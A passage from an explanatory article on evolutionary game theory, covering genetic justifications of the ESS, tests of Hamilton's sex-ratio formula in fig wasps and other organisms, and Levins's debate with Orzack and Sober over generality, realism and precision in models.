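3. Eshel and Feldman calculated this for a behaviour that depends on two loci. Per generation, the allele multiplies by the fitness of its carriers' average behaviour against the residents, divided by the fitness of the residents' average behaviour against themselves. If the ratio is above one, the allele spreads and the population moves on to another stop.
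4. This is the same comparison as in the first ESS condition. If some other behaviour would do better against the residents than they do against each other, an allele that produced it would spread.
5. A stop that no possible new allele can disturb must therefore be an ESS.

The result holds no matter how often the two loci are separated when chromosomes exchange pieces. It also uses the kind of genetic model that critics had used to argue against the gambit. Geneticists had asked where a population with a given set of alleles would settle, and Eshel and Feldman asked whether it would stay there once other alleles could appear.

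A proof that a population can finally settle only at an ESS doesn't show that it gets there. *Modification of genetic constraints on frequency-dependent selection* (1990) simulated populations that were stuck away from the ESS and let genes at a second locus evolve. These genes were expected to bring the population closer to the ESS, but in some cases they didn't. In games with more than two strategies, the genetic resting points were not generally close to an ESS.

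In *Game Changing Mutation*, Hellman and Edhan (2024) model a sexual but haploid population as a game in which the loci are the players and the alleles are their possible moves. Without mutation the population settles at a Nash equilibrium, but each new allele changes the game, so that equilibrium may no longer hold. However, a genotype's fitness in this model doesn't depend on what the rest of the population does, so the model can't represent contests between Hawks and Doves.

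### Rubin's objection

In *The phenotypic gambit* (2016), the philosopher Hannah Rubin argues that the way genotypes map to phenotypes can change the kind of outcome evolution produces, and that a model of phenotypes alone can neither predict nor explain such changes. Even in the long term, she argues, such a model disagrees with one that includes genotypes under some plausible assumptions about the genetics.

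The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows one way such a map can matter. The Nash demand game gives a stranger result. It is the bargaining game described earlier, without the left and right roles. Each animal claims 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10, and both get nothing if their claims total more than 10. The replicator equation has two stable outcomes. Either every animal claims 5, or two thirds claim 4 and one third claim 6.

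Suppose now that AA animals claim 4, Aa animals claim 5 and aa animals claim 6. Neither of those outcomes is possible any longer. If every animal were Aa and claimed 5, half of the offspring would be AA or aa and claim something else, while a population of AA and aa animals would soon produce Aa offspring. Setting the average fitness of the two alleles equal gives a frequency of about 72% for A, and any population that has both alleles moves towards it:

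| Claim | Genotype | Share of animals | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AA | 51% | 4.0 |
| 5 | Aa | 41% | 4.6 |
| 6 | aa | 8% | 3.1 |

All three claims persist, although their payoffs are unequal. The payoffs are correct, and greedy animals keep appearing only because fair ones can't breed true. A biologist who relied on the gambit would probably suspect a mistake in the payoffs or look for a hidden benefit of claiming 6.

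A defender of the streetcar argument can again reply that if an allele made its carriers always claim 5, they would earn 4.6 in a population that averages about 4.2, so the allele would spread until everyone claimed 5. That is correct if such an allele can arise, but the genetics might not allow it.

An animal might, for instance, be a Hawk whenever its two alleles differ and a Dove whenever they match, perhaps because two versions of a protein together can do something that one can't. No allele then guarantees that its carriers will be Hawks. A new allele still does well while it is rare, because it is nearly always paired with a different one. With k equally common alleles, the share of Hawks is 1 − 1/k, so it rises from 50% with two alleles to 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five.

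For V = 2 and C = 2.5, five alleles are enough for the population to reach the ESS, though by an odd route. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population never reaches an endpoint, because another allele could always spread. Ten alleles leave 10% cooperators, and a hundred leave 1%. The phenotypic model predicts the right direction of change, and after enough mutations the frequency it predicts is nearly right too, but cooperation never disappears completely, as the model says it should. In a real population the process would probably stop much earlier, because chance eliminates rare alleles.

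### Which premise carries the weight

Van Cleve lists six assumptions behind the long-term result. Animals choose between two behaviours, fitness is a linear function of the probability of choosing each, and individuals meet in random pairs. The population is large enough for chance not to matter, mutations are rare enough that the population settles before the next one arises, and ordinary haploid or diploid loci control the behaviour.

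Van Cleve worries least about the assumptions on population size and type of locus, since other models can replace them. The restriction to two behaviours is more important. In some versions of rock–paper–scissors, which has three, the population moves away from the ESS. Straight-line fitness suits a choice between Hawk and Dove, but not a trait like body size. When fitness does not follow a straight line, a population at an ESS can resist every mutant while populations close to it evolve further away. Biologists call such a state a "Garden of Eden", because no population could have evolved into it.

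The genetic system can also change which behaviour selection favours. Fisher's argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters assumes that the controlling gene is on a chromosome other than the sex chromosomes. A father passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, so a gene on the Y that made him produce only sons would reach all of his offspring instead of half. It would spread even as females became scarce. An ESS calculation can include this effect only if the modeller knows which chromosome carries the gene, and the gambit was meant to let modellers work without that knowledge.

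For a two-strategy game like Hawk–Dove, though, most of the listed assumptions are reasonable, and the defence depends mainly on the supply of mutations. The theorem concerns whether a resting point is stable against every possible mutant, but it does not show that the necessary mutant is possible in a particular species, or that it will arise before the environment changes and alters the payoffs. The prediction above held because the example assumed that the B allele could exist. Mathematics cannot establish whether real stags have a similar allele, so the gambit is safer for some behaviours than for others.

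### What geneticists have found

The genetics of most behaviours look fairly favourable to the gambit. York (2018), in *Assessing the Genetic Landscape of Animal Behavior*, compiled more than 1,000 loci associated with differences in behaviour. Earlier research on mice, flies, worms and humans had found that a few loci usually have moderate to large effects and many more have small ones. *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* similarly reports that multiple genetic changes, each with a modest effect, contributed to the striking behavioural differences between the island's mice and their mainland relatives. When many genes affect a behaviour, mutation can adjust it in many ways, and the behaviour is less likely to get stuck at 50% because of a single pair of alleles. However, the number of loci doesn't show whether their effects are additive, and the result for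 several loci depended on that.

Leaving out genetics looks much harder to justify for some mating tactics. In the ruff, a wading bird, and in the white-throated sparrow, these tactics depend on supergenes, which here are long stretches of chromosome that have flipped round and so pass to the offspring as a block. *Divergent alternative mating tactics in convergent male reproductive morphs* notes that this stabilizes sets of traits that work well together but constrains the evolution of further types.

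The sparrow comes close to the example in which only Aa animals are Hawks. Its more aggressive, white-striped birds nearly always have one flipped copy and one ordinary copy, while the tan-striped birds have two ordinary copies. White-striped birds therefore don't breed true. They usually pair with tan-striped birds rather than at random, and about half the chicks of such a pair are white-striped and half tan-striped. The ruff's supergene is millions of years old, so the long run can be very long.

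Even careful measurements of fitness can lead to wrong predictions if a biologist leaves out genetics. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* accepts that researchers can often study the costs and benefits of a behaviour without genetics, but describes cases where the gambit's predictions are wrong. Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda are a known example, though it concerns coat colour rather than behaviour. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, and larger sheep tend to have higher fitness, yet the dark ones became rarer. Sheep with two copies of the dark allele did worse than sheep with one, although both kinds look the same.

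Most direct tests of "the phenotypic gambit" are narrower than Grafen's bet, checking only whether the correlation between two observable traits matches the correlation between the genes behind them. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* found that the two matched well enough for blue tit nestlings' traits taken together. But for docility and aggression when handled, the observed correlation was −0.46 and the genetic one −0.75. Much of the variation in both traits came from residual effects that were less strongly correlated, which made the observed correlation weaker than the genetic one.

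A test published in 2026, *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, found that boldness and survival were correlated at both levels. According to the paper, the match may be easier to find in a laboratory, where conditions vary less. These results help biologists judge whether selection on one trait will also change another. They don't show whether a population has reached an ESS, because the correlations could match perfectly in a population stuck far from one.

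Testing Grafen's bet requires a behaviour whose genetics and effects on fitness can both be studied. *Beyond the phenotypic gambit* (Springer, Crespi and Swanson, 2011) suggests looking at behaviour that doesn't involve a brain. In possums and silverfish, sperm swim more efficiently in pairs, but only one of the two can fertilize the egg, so each has to "decide" when to abandon its partner. Such interactions can depend on direct contact between molecules, and single mutations can change them measurably. A biologist could then compare the variants that mutation produces with those that an ESS would need.

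## Studies that put measured numbers into the models

Some researchers have tried to predict an exact figure from a game model and check it against real organisms. They have had the most success predicting how many of a mother's offspring should be sons, a question older than the Hawk–Dove game.

### Hamilton's formula for the share of sons

Fisher's argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population, but in many small insects they don't. In some wasps, a few females lay their eggs in the same fly pupa or fig, the offspring mate with each other where they grew up, and only the mated daughters leave to find a new host. If a lone mother has many sons, most of them are wasted, because they compete with their brothers to mate with their sisters. Biologists call this local mate competition.

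Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, calculated which share of sons would be "unbeatable" if exactly n mothers used each host and all had broods of the same size. He measured a mother's success by adding up her daughters and the females that her sons inseminated. His idea of an unbeatable share is much the same as the ESS, which Maynard Smith and Price defined six years later.

Suppose two mothers share a host and lay 100 eggs each. If both have 50 sons, each has 50 daughters, and her sons mate with half of the 100 females, so she scores 100. A mother that has only 25 sons does better. She has 75 daughters, and her sons, now a third of the males, mate with a third of the 125 females, which brings her score to about 117. Equal numbers are therefore not stable. But if the other mother already has 25 sons, no other number does better than 25:

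| Sons among her 100 eggs | Her daughters | Females her sons inseminate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 47.1 | 137.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 68.9 | 148.9 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 30 | 70 | 79.1 | 149.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 83.3 | 133.3 |

For any number of mothers, let one of them have a share y of sons while the others have a share x. The share of sons in the whole host is then X = [y + (n − 1)x]/n, and there are (1 − X)/X females for every male. Her success per egg is

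(1 − y) + y(1 − X)/X.

At the stable share, a small change in y brings no gain when y equals x. Differentiating with respect to y and then setting y = x gives

(n − 1)/(nx) − 2,

which is zero when x = (n − 1)/2n. The stable share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 33% for three and 45% for ten, and it approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which can't be literally right. Hamilton took it to mean that she should have no more sons than she needs to fertilize all her daughters.

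The formula depends on some genetics. If a gene on the Y chromosome controlled the share of sons, Hamilton's calculation would give (n − 1)/n, exactly twice as many. Wasps need a different correction. Their sons come from unfertilized eggs and their daughters from fertilized ones, which lets a mother control the sex of each egg. When brothers and sisters mate, this system also makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, so selection favours even fewer sons. According to Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, the corrected share is the original one multiplied by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1):

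| Mothers per host | Share of sons, basic formula | Share of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

This correction assumes that every host has the same number of mothers. Where the number varies, the size of the correction depends on the population's average inbreeding. The prediction for two mothers can range from 25% with no inbreeding to 17% with complete inbreeding. Biologists can measure inbreeding with genetic markers or estimate it from the usual number of mothers per host.

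### Counting sons in figs

Fig wasps are convenient for testing the formula. A female enters a fig and lays her eggs in the flowers inside. In many species she then dies there, so a biologist can open the fig shortly before the offspring leave and count the dead mothers as well as their sons and daughters. Other researchers tie mesh bags around figs and put in a known number of wasps.

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical shares of sons of about 10% in figs with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. Greeff and Kjellberg compared 36 data sets from 25 species with the theory, which nearly always predicted the direction of change correctly. The share of sons fell when it should have risen in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers.

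With two mothers, 16 of 24 species had fewer sons than predicted, and with three mothers, 17 of 20 did. On average, the share of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction for two mothers and 4.3 points below for three. These predictions are very accurate compared with those of Hawk–Dove, where modest errors in V and C can shift the prediction by tens of percentage points.

Greeff and Kjellberg nevertheless think that biologists have exaggerated the fit. Part of their case comes from Steven Orzack, who objected that most fig wasp studies test averages, although the theory is about individual mothers. If half the mothers in a species had 10% sons and the other half had 32%, the average would be 21%, as predicted for two mothers, but none of them would be following the predicted strategy. Real broods vary more than they would if every egg had the same chance of being male, and nobody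 has checked whether fig wasps inherit these differences.

Selection may also be too weak near the best sex ratio to make mothers match it very closely. When every other female has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother with 10% sons is 80% fitter than one with 50%, so selection for a biased ratio is strong. It almost disappears close to the best value. In Greeff and Kjellberg's example, two mothers lay 210 eggs each and the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. The best number also shifts slightly with what the other mother does, so some scatter around the prediction is expected.

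Scatter wouldn't explain why most species have fewer sons than predicted. One of many possible explanations is that sons die more often than daughters before anyone counts them. In the wasp *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, about 23% of male larvae die, compared with about 4% of females. If two mothers laid exactly the predicted 21% sons, these deaths would leave about 18% among the adults, more than three points below the prediction. But in a related species, more daughters than sons die. Biologists may also have miscounted the mothers. Some figs contain two wasp species that look alike, and some mothers fight so fiercely that one lays few eggs or none. In both cases, counting dead females overstates the effective number of mothers, which makes the predicted share of sons too high. But mothers of many species leave the fig after laying. Missing them makes the prediction too low, and correcting it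 would widen the gap.

### A simple rule behind the curve

A female wasp might come close to the predicted curve without responding to the number of other mothers. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed females of five species with ether an hour after they had begun to lay. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were sons, compared with 14% to 21% for females that laid for their whole lives, because the wasps lay most of their male eggs first.

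Suppose every wasp lays 20 sons and then only daughters, in a fig with room for 180 eggs. A lone mother has 11% sons. Two mothers have room for 90 eggs each, so 22% of their offspring are sons, and with four mothers the share is 44%. These figures are close to those typical of fig wasps, and the figure for two mothers is within a percentage point of the corrected formula's prediction, although no female in the example changes her behaviour.

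This weakens the inference from a good numerical fit to finely tuned behaviour, and Wang and colleagues call the adjustment "non-quantitative" in their title. It doesn't refute the theory, since selection could have favoured "sons first" because it gives roughly the right share. But the simple rule can't explain all the results. Greeff and Kjellberg describe experiments on two species in which researchers put several females into a fig but prevented all except one from producing offspring, by cutting off their egg-laying organs or irradiating them. The remaining mother had more sons than she would have had alone, so females of these species do seem to respond to the presence of other females.

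In 39 fig wasp species, single mothers averaged about 12% sons, more than existing models predict. Those models count only matings, and assume that one male is enough to mate with all the females. But males also have to chew a tunnel through the wall of the fig to let their sisters out, and if they fail, the whole brood dies inside. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, one male got through the wall 63% of the time, and four males together did so 89% of the time.

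### Wasps far from the curve

The formula is far off for a few wasps. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* describes *Melittobia* wasps, in which a lone mother has about 2% sons and the share hardly changes when more mothers join her. In the wild, one species had between 1 and 36 mothers per host, with an average of 6.7. For seven mothers, the corrected formula gives 41% sons, about twenty times the observed share.

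*Sclerodermus* wasps are nearly as extreme. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports an average of 3.2% sons in 110 broods of *Sclerodermus harmandi*. The share of sons rose with the number of mothers, as the theory predicts, but stayed far below the predicted values. Each mother contributed about 0.8 sons, regardless of how many other mothers were present.

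Theorists have tried to explain this by adding cooperation between the mothers. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, describe its success as qualitative rather than quantitative. Their own explanation is that some mothers dominate the production of males and suppress the sons of others. This lowers the number of sons immediately and, over many generations, also changes the share of sons that selection favours. The second effect makes sense because, if one mother produces all the sons in a host, they compete only with their brothers, and she is in much the same position as a mother on her own.

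The basic model treats all mothers in a host as equals. This simplification matters little for most fig wasps but probably matters a great deal for *Sclerodermus*, and a biologist could not have learned this from the formula alone.

### From one number to several

The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae, and the males can't fly, so they mate where they emerge. Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, studied cases where a second female lays in a fresh pupa nearby after the first has left. Males from the first pupa are already there when the second female's daughters emerge, but most of the first female's daughters may have left by the time the second female's sons emerge.

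The researchers measured how unequal this competition was by using a strain with red eyes, because the eye colour of a red-eyed female's daughters shows which kind of male mated with her. In calculations based on these measurements, males from the first pupa were 76% as successful with the second pupa's females as the males that grew up there. Males from the second pupa were only 19% as successful with the first pupa's females as the males that grew up in the first.

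With these numbers the model gives exact shares of sons, but Shuker and colleagues set out to test predictions about direction. A second female should have a larger share of sons in a fresh pupa if another female has already used a pupa nearby. If she lays in both pupae, she should put relatively more of her sons in the used one. The females did adjust in the predicted directions. Shuker and colleagues regard this part of biology as the one where a quantitative fit is most realistic, yet adding one complication led them to return to predicting directions.

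Sex ratios allow numeric predictions for three fairly clear reasons. The share of sons is already a number, so the biologist can compare it directly with the model's result. The payoffs are daughters and matings, which can be counted in principle, so nobody needs to decide how many offspring a wound is worth. The formula also has very few unknowns, and a researcher can count the mothers before checking the sex of any offspring, which leaves little room for adjusting the model until it fits. Fights between animals are much less convenient in all three respects.

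### Putting a price on a spider's web

In 1988 Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert used field data to estimate the payoffs of real fights. They studied *Agelenopsis aperta*, a funnel-web spider from the south-western United States that fights over webs and the territory around them. One population lived in dry grassland, where few sites offer enough prey and shelter from the heat. The other lived in woodland beside a stream, where good sites are easy to find. They estimated how much a site added to a female's reproduction and what she risked in a fight, then calculated an ESS for each habitat.

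The grassland spiders behaved broadly as the model predicted, but the streamside spiders did not. Good sites were so plentiful by the stream that an intruder should have left an occupied web without a contest, yet intruders often stayed to display and fight.

Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that spiders from the surrounding dry country kept moving in and breeding with the streamside population, which would stop it from adapting fully to its own habitat. In their earlier review, they had written that ESS theory assumes only that there is enough genetic variation for selection to work on. If their explanation is right, a population can have plenty of variation and still fail to reach its ESS because unsuitable genes keep arriving. The prediction could then be wrong even if the payoffs were accurate. But inaccurate payoff estimates could produce the same mismatch, and a biologist can't tell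 from the contest data alone which of the two happened.

### Fights as a series of measurements

Hawk–Dove treats a fight as a single choice, so it leaves out how long the fight lasts and who gives up. The sequential assessment game includes both. Two rivals don't know which of them is stronger. Each round of fighting gives them a rough indication, and they average these indications as a statistician estimates a mean from a sample. An animal gives up once it is confident enough that it is the weaker one.

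Well-matched rivals should fight for longer because they need more rounds to tell which is stronger. Suppose one animal is stronger by 1 unit, and each round gives an estimate of that difference with a standard error of 2 units. After one round, the weaker animal has a 31% chance of mistakenly judging itself the stronger. The chance falls to 16% after four rounds and about 2% after sixteen. If the difference is only a quarter of a unit, the chance is still 31% after sixteen rounds.

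In 1990 Magnus Enquist, Olof Leimar and colleagues compared the model with fights between male cichlids. As described earlier, it predicted the order of events correctly, which was a qualitative success. Leimar and McNamara note that the model also agrees broadly with fights between red deer stags, which roar, then walk side by side and finally lock antlers, but that fights in some other species have no clear phases.

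A test published in 1991 went further, using contests between male bowl and doily spiders. The males fight, sometimes to the death, over the webs of females, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Leimar, Steven Austad and Enquist adapted the model to include injuries and fitted its parameters to data on real contests. Leimar and McNamara report that the model successfully fitted the data, including whether a fight ended in a lethal injury or in one male giving up.

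This agreement is a real achievement for a model of fighting, but the researchers chose the parameter values that best matched the spider data. Hamilton's formula, by contrast, predicts 25% sons for two mothers before anyone has counted the wasps in a fig. The spider study therefore shows that the model can produce fights like the ones observed, but another model with a similar number of adjustable parameters might do the same. Critics have also questioned the model's central assumption that an animal compares its own condition with its opponent's. They have argued that in many contests it mainly learns about just one of the two. According to Leimar and McNamara, game theorists had not explored this possibility.

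### The speckled wood butterfly

Parameters are difficult to fit and the fits can be disputed, so a clear result from a simple experiment is attractive. The best-known one in this field comes from the speckled wood butterfly. Males wait for females in sunlit patches on the forest floor. If another male arrives, the two spiral around each other in the air until one leaves.

Game theorists had shown that animals could settle such disputes by a convention in which owners stay and intruders leave, like the first and second arrivals in the earlier version of Hawk–Dove. In a field experiment, Nick Davies netted the owner of a sunlit patch, waited for another male to take over and then released the first. The new owner won every time, after a brief contest. A few moments of possession seemed enough to reverse the roles, which is what a convention would produce and is hard to explain by differences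 in strength.

Later work didn't confirm it. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which an owner left its patch for a while and another male moved in. When the first male returned, it typically fought the newcomer and won the patch back. In a large outdoor cage, a male's chances of winning also depended on whether it had recently met females near the territory, and males that had met females persisted in contests for longer.

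The cage result fits a different game, in which both animals keep displaying until one gives up, and the one that values the prize more holds out longer. Leimar and McNamara think that owners in general tend to win because they are stronger or more motivated, not because of a convention. Finding that owners win was a weak test of the theory, because several quite different models predict it. Swapping the owners was a much better test, but others who studied the same species didn't get the same result. A model's success in predicting the kind of outcome can therefore be as unreliable as success in predicting a number, especially if it rests on one experiment.

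### Games measured in a dish

Cells in a laboratory have some of the same advantages as study subjects as wasps in a fig. The cells multiply within hours or days, and a researcher can mix two types in any proportion and count them. The payoff can simply be a growth rate.

In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues used this approach on lung cancer, in *Fibroblasts and alectinib switch the evolutionary games played by non-small cell lung cancer*. They grew cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib together with resistant ones, starting from different proportions, and measured how fast each type grew. They then plotted each type's growth rate against the proportions and drew a straight line through the points. The two ends of the line give two payoffs, which are the type's growth rates when nearly all its neighbours are sensitive and when nearly all are resistant. The lines for the two cell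 types together give all four payoffs in the matrix.

They did this with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that surround many tumours. In cultures with neither, each type of cancer cell could invade the other, so the model predicts coexistence, as in Hawk–Dove. When they added the drug, the fibroblasts or both, the resistant cells did better at every mix. The growth rates are exact measurements, but the main finding is again about the kind of outcome. The predicted coexistence is also an extrapolation, because the assay measures growth over a short period rather than until the mixture settles.

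A payoff matrix measured like this captures the net effect of the cells' interactions, even if the researcher doesn't know how the cells interact. Liao and Tlsty (2014), in *Evolutionary game theory for physical and biological scientists. II*, show that three different mechanisms can lead to the same equation, in which a type's growth rate depends on the proportions of the two types. Cells might divide when they bump into each other, or pass on genes when they touch, so that one type turns into the other. They might also respond, without touching, to signalling molecules that their neighbours release. Data that fit the equation therefore can't show which mechanism is at work. As with the stag and the insect, the difference would matter once conditions changed, for example if a new drug blocked the signals.

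Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017), in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, instead calculated payoffs from the mechanism. As payoffs, they used growth rates predicted by models of nearly all the chemical reactions in a yeast or *E. coli* cell. Biologists build these models from the cell's genome and can use them to predict how fast the cell will grow on a given diet.

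Zomorrodi and Segrè began with the yeast that shares sugar. Their model gave all three outcomes seen in earlier experiments. Non-producers won if making the enzyme took a lot of the cell's resources or the producers kept little of the sugar, producers won if it took few resources and they kept a lot, and the two coexisted in between. Adding glucose reduced the share of producers and eventually eliminated them, as it had in real cultures. However, Zomorrodi and Segrè didn't measure the resources used to make the enzyme or the share of sugar kept, but varied both over a wide range. The calculation therefore shows which outcomes are possible and under roughly what conditions, but it doesn't predict the share of producers in a particular flask.

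Zomorrodi and Segrè made a more demanding comparison for *E. coli*. Some cells produced an amino acid and leaked part of it, and others had lost the ability to make it. The model predicted how strongly selection would favour one type at different proportions of the two. Its predictions fell within the range of published measurements when producers were in the majority, but underestimated the strength of selection when non-producers were. Nobody knew how much of each amino acid natural strains leak, so they again had to try many values.

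They then repeated the calculation for 189 pairs of amino acids. For 139 of them, the same two partnerships were possible over a similar range of leakage. Either a cell that made both amino acids supported one that made neither, or two cells that each made a different one supplied each other. A simple model that ignored the chemistry could have described all 139 in the same way. For the other 50, metabolic details changed the pattern, and a modeller would have needed to know the chemistry to identify those pairs.

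Measured numbers can also show that a model lacks something other than accurate payoffs. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, describe an experiment in which people with unequal wealth or productivity paid into a common pot. Models that started from random behaviour often failed to match what the players did, but they were much more accurate when they started from the players' real initial behaviour. In another experiment, three strains of *E. coli* grew for two weeks in 3D-printed containers with a steady flow of nutrients. The strains didn't follow the rock–paper–scissors cycle that the classical model predicts. Simulations could account for the results once the researchers included the movement of nutrients and toxin through the containers.

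## Whether a model must give up generality, realism or precision

The models that best matched measurements in these studies covered narrow subjects, such as animals that mate where they grew up or a single species of spider. The Hawk–Dove model applies to snakes, stags and drivers, but it rarely gives a number that anyone can check. In 1966 Levins argued that biologists must choose between advantages such as generality and precision, and biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

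### A hundred equations

Levins gave three reasons why the all-inclusive model described earlier, with its hundred simultaneous equations, would fail:

1. There are too many quantities to measure, and biologists had only vague definitions of some of them.
2. No formula solves the equations, and they were too much for even the good computers of the time.
3. If someone did solve them, the answer would consist of fractions made of long sums of products, which "would have no meaning for us".

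The third reason is the least obvious, but game models illustrate it well. In Hawk–Dove the stable share of Hawks is V/C, and anyone can see what happens to it when C rises. Now take a game with three strategies, and set each strategy's payoff against itself to zero, which the rule about adding constants allows. Let strategy 1 get a against strategy 2 and b against strategy 3. Strategy 2 gets c against 1 and d against 3, and strategy 3 gets e against 1 and f against 2. If there is a mix at which all three do equally well, the share of strategy 1 in it is

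(ad + bf − df)/(ad + bf − df + de + bc − be + cf + ae − ac).

It is hard to tell from this fraction whether raising b helps strategy 1. With ten strategies, the numerator alone has nearly 1.5 million terms, each a product of nine payoffs.

Levins concluded that biologists need models simple enough to manage, and that such a model can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He didn't define these terms, but roughly, a general model covers many species or situations, a realistic one has assumptions close to the facts, and a precise one gives exact results.

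### Three strategies, and where Hawk–Dove belongs

Some biologists give up generality. Levins's examples include C. S. Holling, who studied small mammals that prey on the European pine sawfly, and Kenneth Watt, who modelled the yield of fisheries. They included only the quantities that matter for an organism's short-term behaviour, measured them fairly accurately, and used a computer to calculate testable predictions about that organism.

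Others give up realism. Levins put E. H. Kerner, Egbert Leigh and most physicists who move into population biology in this group. They derived exact results from general predator-prey equations that left out time lags, the animals' physical condition and the effect of crowding within a species on its population growth. They hoped that the false assumptions would largely cancel out, and that any mismatch with nature would show them which complication to add next. Physicists do much the same when they start by ignoring friction.

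Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision, working with the loosely specified curves described earlier.

Hawk–Dove's equations put it with the physicists' models. Given V and C, they yield the share of Hawks in any species to any number of decimal places, and they leave out at least as much as the predator–prey equations. But biologists mostly use Hawk–Dove as Levins used his own models, to predict a kind of outcome or the direction of a change.

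A modeller could also build the game in Levins's style from the start, assuming only that Hawks do better than Doves when rare and worse when common, and that their advantage falls smoothly as their share rises. The advantage is then zero at exactly one mix, and the population settles there. If deadlier wounds reduce the Hawks' advantage at every mix that includes Hawks, the population settles at a lower share of Hawks. This argument gives the two main qualitative results of the payoff table without V, C or the assumption that the advantage falls in a straight line. It also covers populations for which the table would be wrong, but it can't be used to work out whether the share of Hawks is 40% or 4%.

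### Orzack and Sober add a term

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Levins had neither defined his terms nor shown that they conflict. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, proposed these definitions:

- One model is more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems.
- One model is more realistic than another if it takes account of more independent variables that are known to have an effect.
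- A model is precise if it generates point predictions, meaning single values instead of ranges or directions.

On these definitions, a biologist can improve a model in one respect without losing anything in the others. Their example starts with a population of N individuals that grows at the rate rN, so each individual adds the same amount however crowded the population is. Adding a term gives rN + αN², where a negative α means that crowding slows growth. The longer equation covers crowded populations as well as uncrowded ones, because α can be zero. It is also more realistic, because it includes one more factor. With numbers for r and α, it gives point predictions just as the shorter one does.

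We can do the same with Hawk–Dove. Let k be the number of offspring a Hawk loses because of its heavy muscles (half an offspring in the earlier example). A Hawk's advantage is then (V − Cx)/2 − k, and the stable share of Hawks is (V − 2k)/C. The original game is the special case in which k is zero, so the new version seems to gain realism and generality without losing anything.

Twenty years later, Evans and many other ecologists took this idea further, arguing that simpler models are usually less general than complex ones. The Occam's Typewriter blog post *Simple models can lead to generality in ecology* (2013), which quotes their argument, calls their paper "obviously wrong" but worth reading because one has to think about why.

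### Levins's reply

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) complained that Orzack and Sober had turned a discussion of model building into a discussion of models themselves. He had been writing about the decisions biologists make as their work proceeds, and had meant the three strategies as tendencies without sharp borders.

Levins's main argument was that increasing the three qualities is different from maximizing them. If extra terms always improved all three, he asked, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" Every model that biologists could build at present can be plotted as a point on a chart of generality against realism. A poor model lies near the corner where both are low, and almost any change improves both. A good model lies near the outer edge, where a large gain in one quality requires giving up some of the other. Orzack and Sober's example shows only that the first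 equation was not at the edge.

The question is fair, but the chart doesn't prove Levins's case. If one model were the best in both respects, the edge would have a corner at that model and nobody would have to choose. Levins thought such models would be rare, and that anyone who believed one existed should have to show it.

He also denied that zero is "just another number" in biology. With r = 0.1, a population grows forever if crowding has no effect, but stops growing at 1,000 if α = −0.0001. Any negative α, however small, puts a limit on growth, and a biologist who adds the term has to look for crowding and perhaps run an experiment to exclude it. His argument is convincing for population growth but less so for the Hawks' muscles. With V = 2 and C = 5, raising k from zero to 0.01 lowers the share of Hawks only from 40% to 39.6%, so setting k to zero gives almost the same result as setting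 it to a small positive number.

His point about precision applies better to the muscles. Orzack and Sober treated precision as all or nothing, whereas Levins treated it as a matter of degree, and he noted that an extra quantity can make predictions less exact if it is hard to measure. Suppose a biologist estimates V as 2, C as 5 and k as 0.5, and these happen to be correct. As far as the biologist knows, V and C could each be wrong by 20%, and k by 50%:

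| Model | Best estimate of the share of Hawks | Range allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Without k | 40% | 27% to 60% |
| With k | 20% | 2% to 48% |

The simpler model gives the narrower range, but the true share, 20%, lies outside it. The more realistic model's range includes the true share but is too wide to be very informative. Levins had this kind of choice in mind. Under Orzack and Sober's definition, there is no such choice, because both models give a point prediction.

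Adding detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins's example is plant growth, which depends on nutrients. A model with the single variable "nutrients" is vague but true. If a modeller replaces it with zinc and magnesium, the model implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter. Similarly, C covers every kind of harm from a fight, and a modeller who replaced it with "risk of death" and "energy used" would leave out lost time.

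Levins added that a model's qualities depend on how people use it. A biologist can take a result as a claim about one population, about what happens if nothing else interferes, or only about the direction in which one process pushes. Levins also wrote that modellers lean towards general, unrealistic and precise models when they want to show that a common-sense expectation need not be true. The first game models of fighting fit this purpose very well. Many biologists had expected selection among individuals to produce all-out fighting, and one clear counterexample was enough to show that it need not.

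This flexibility makes his claim harder to test, though. If the same model can be general for one user and specific for another, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a modeler had gained generality without giving up realism or precision.

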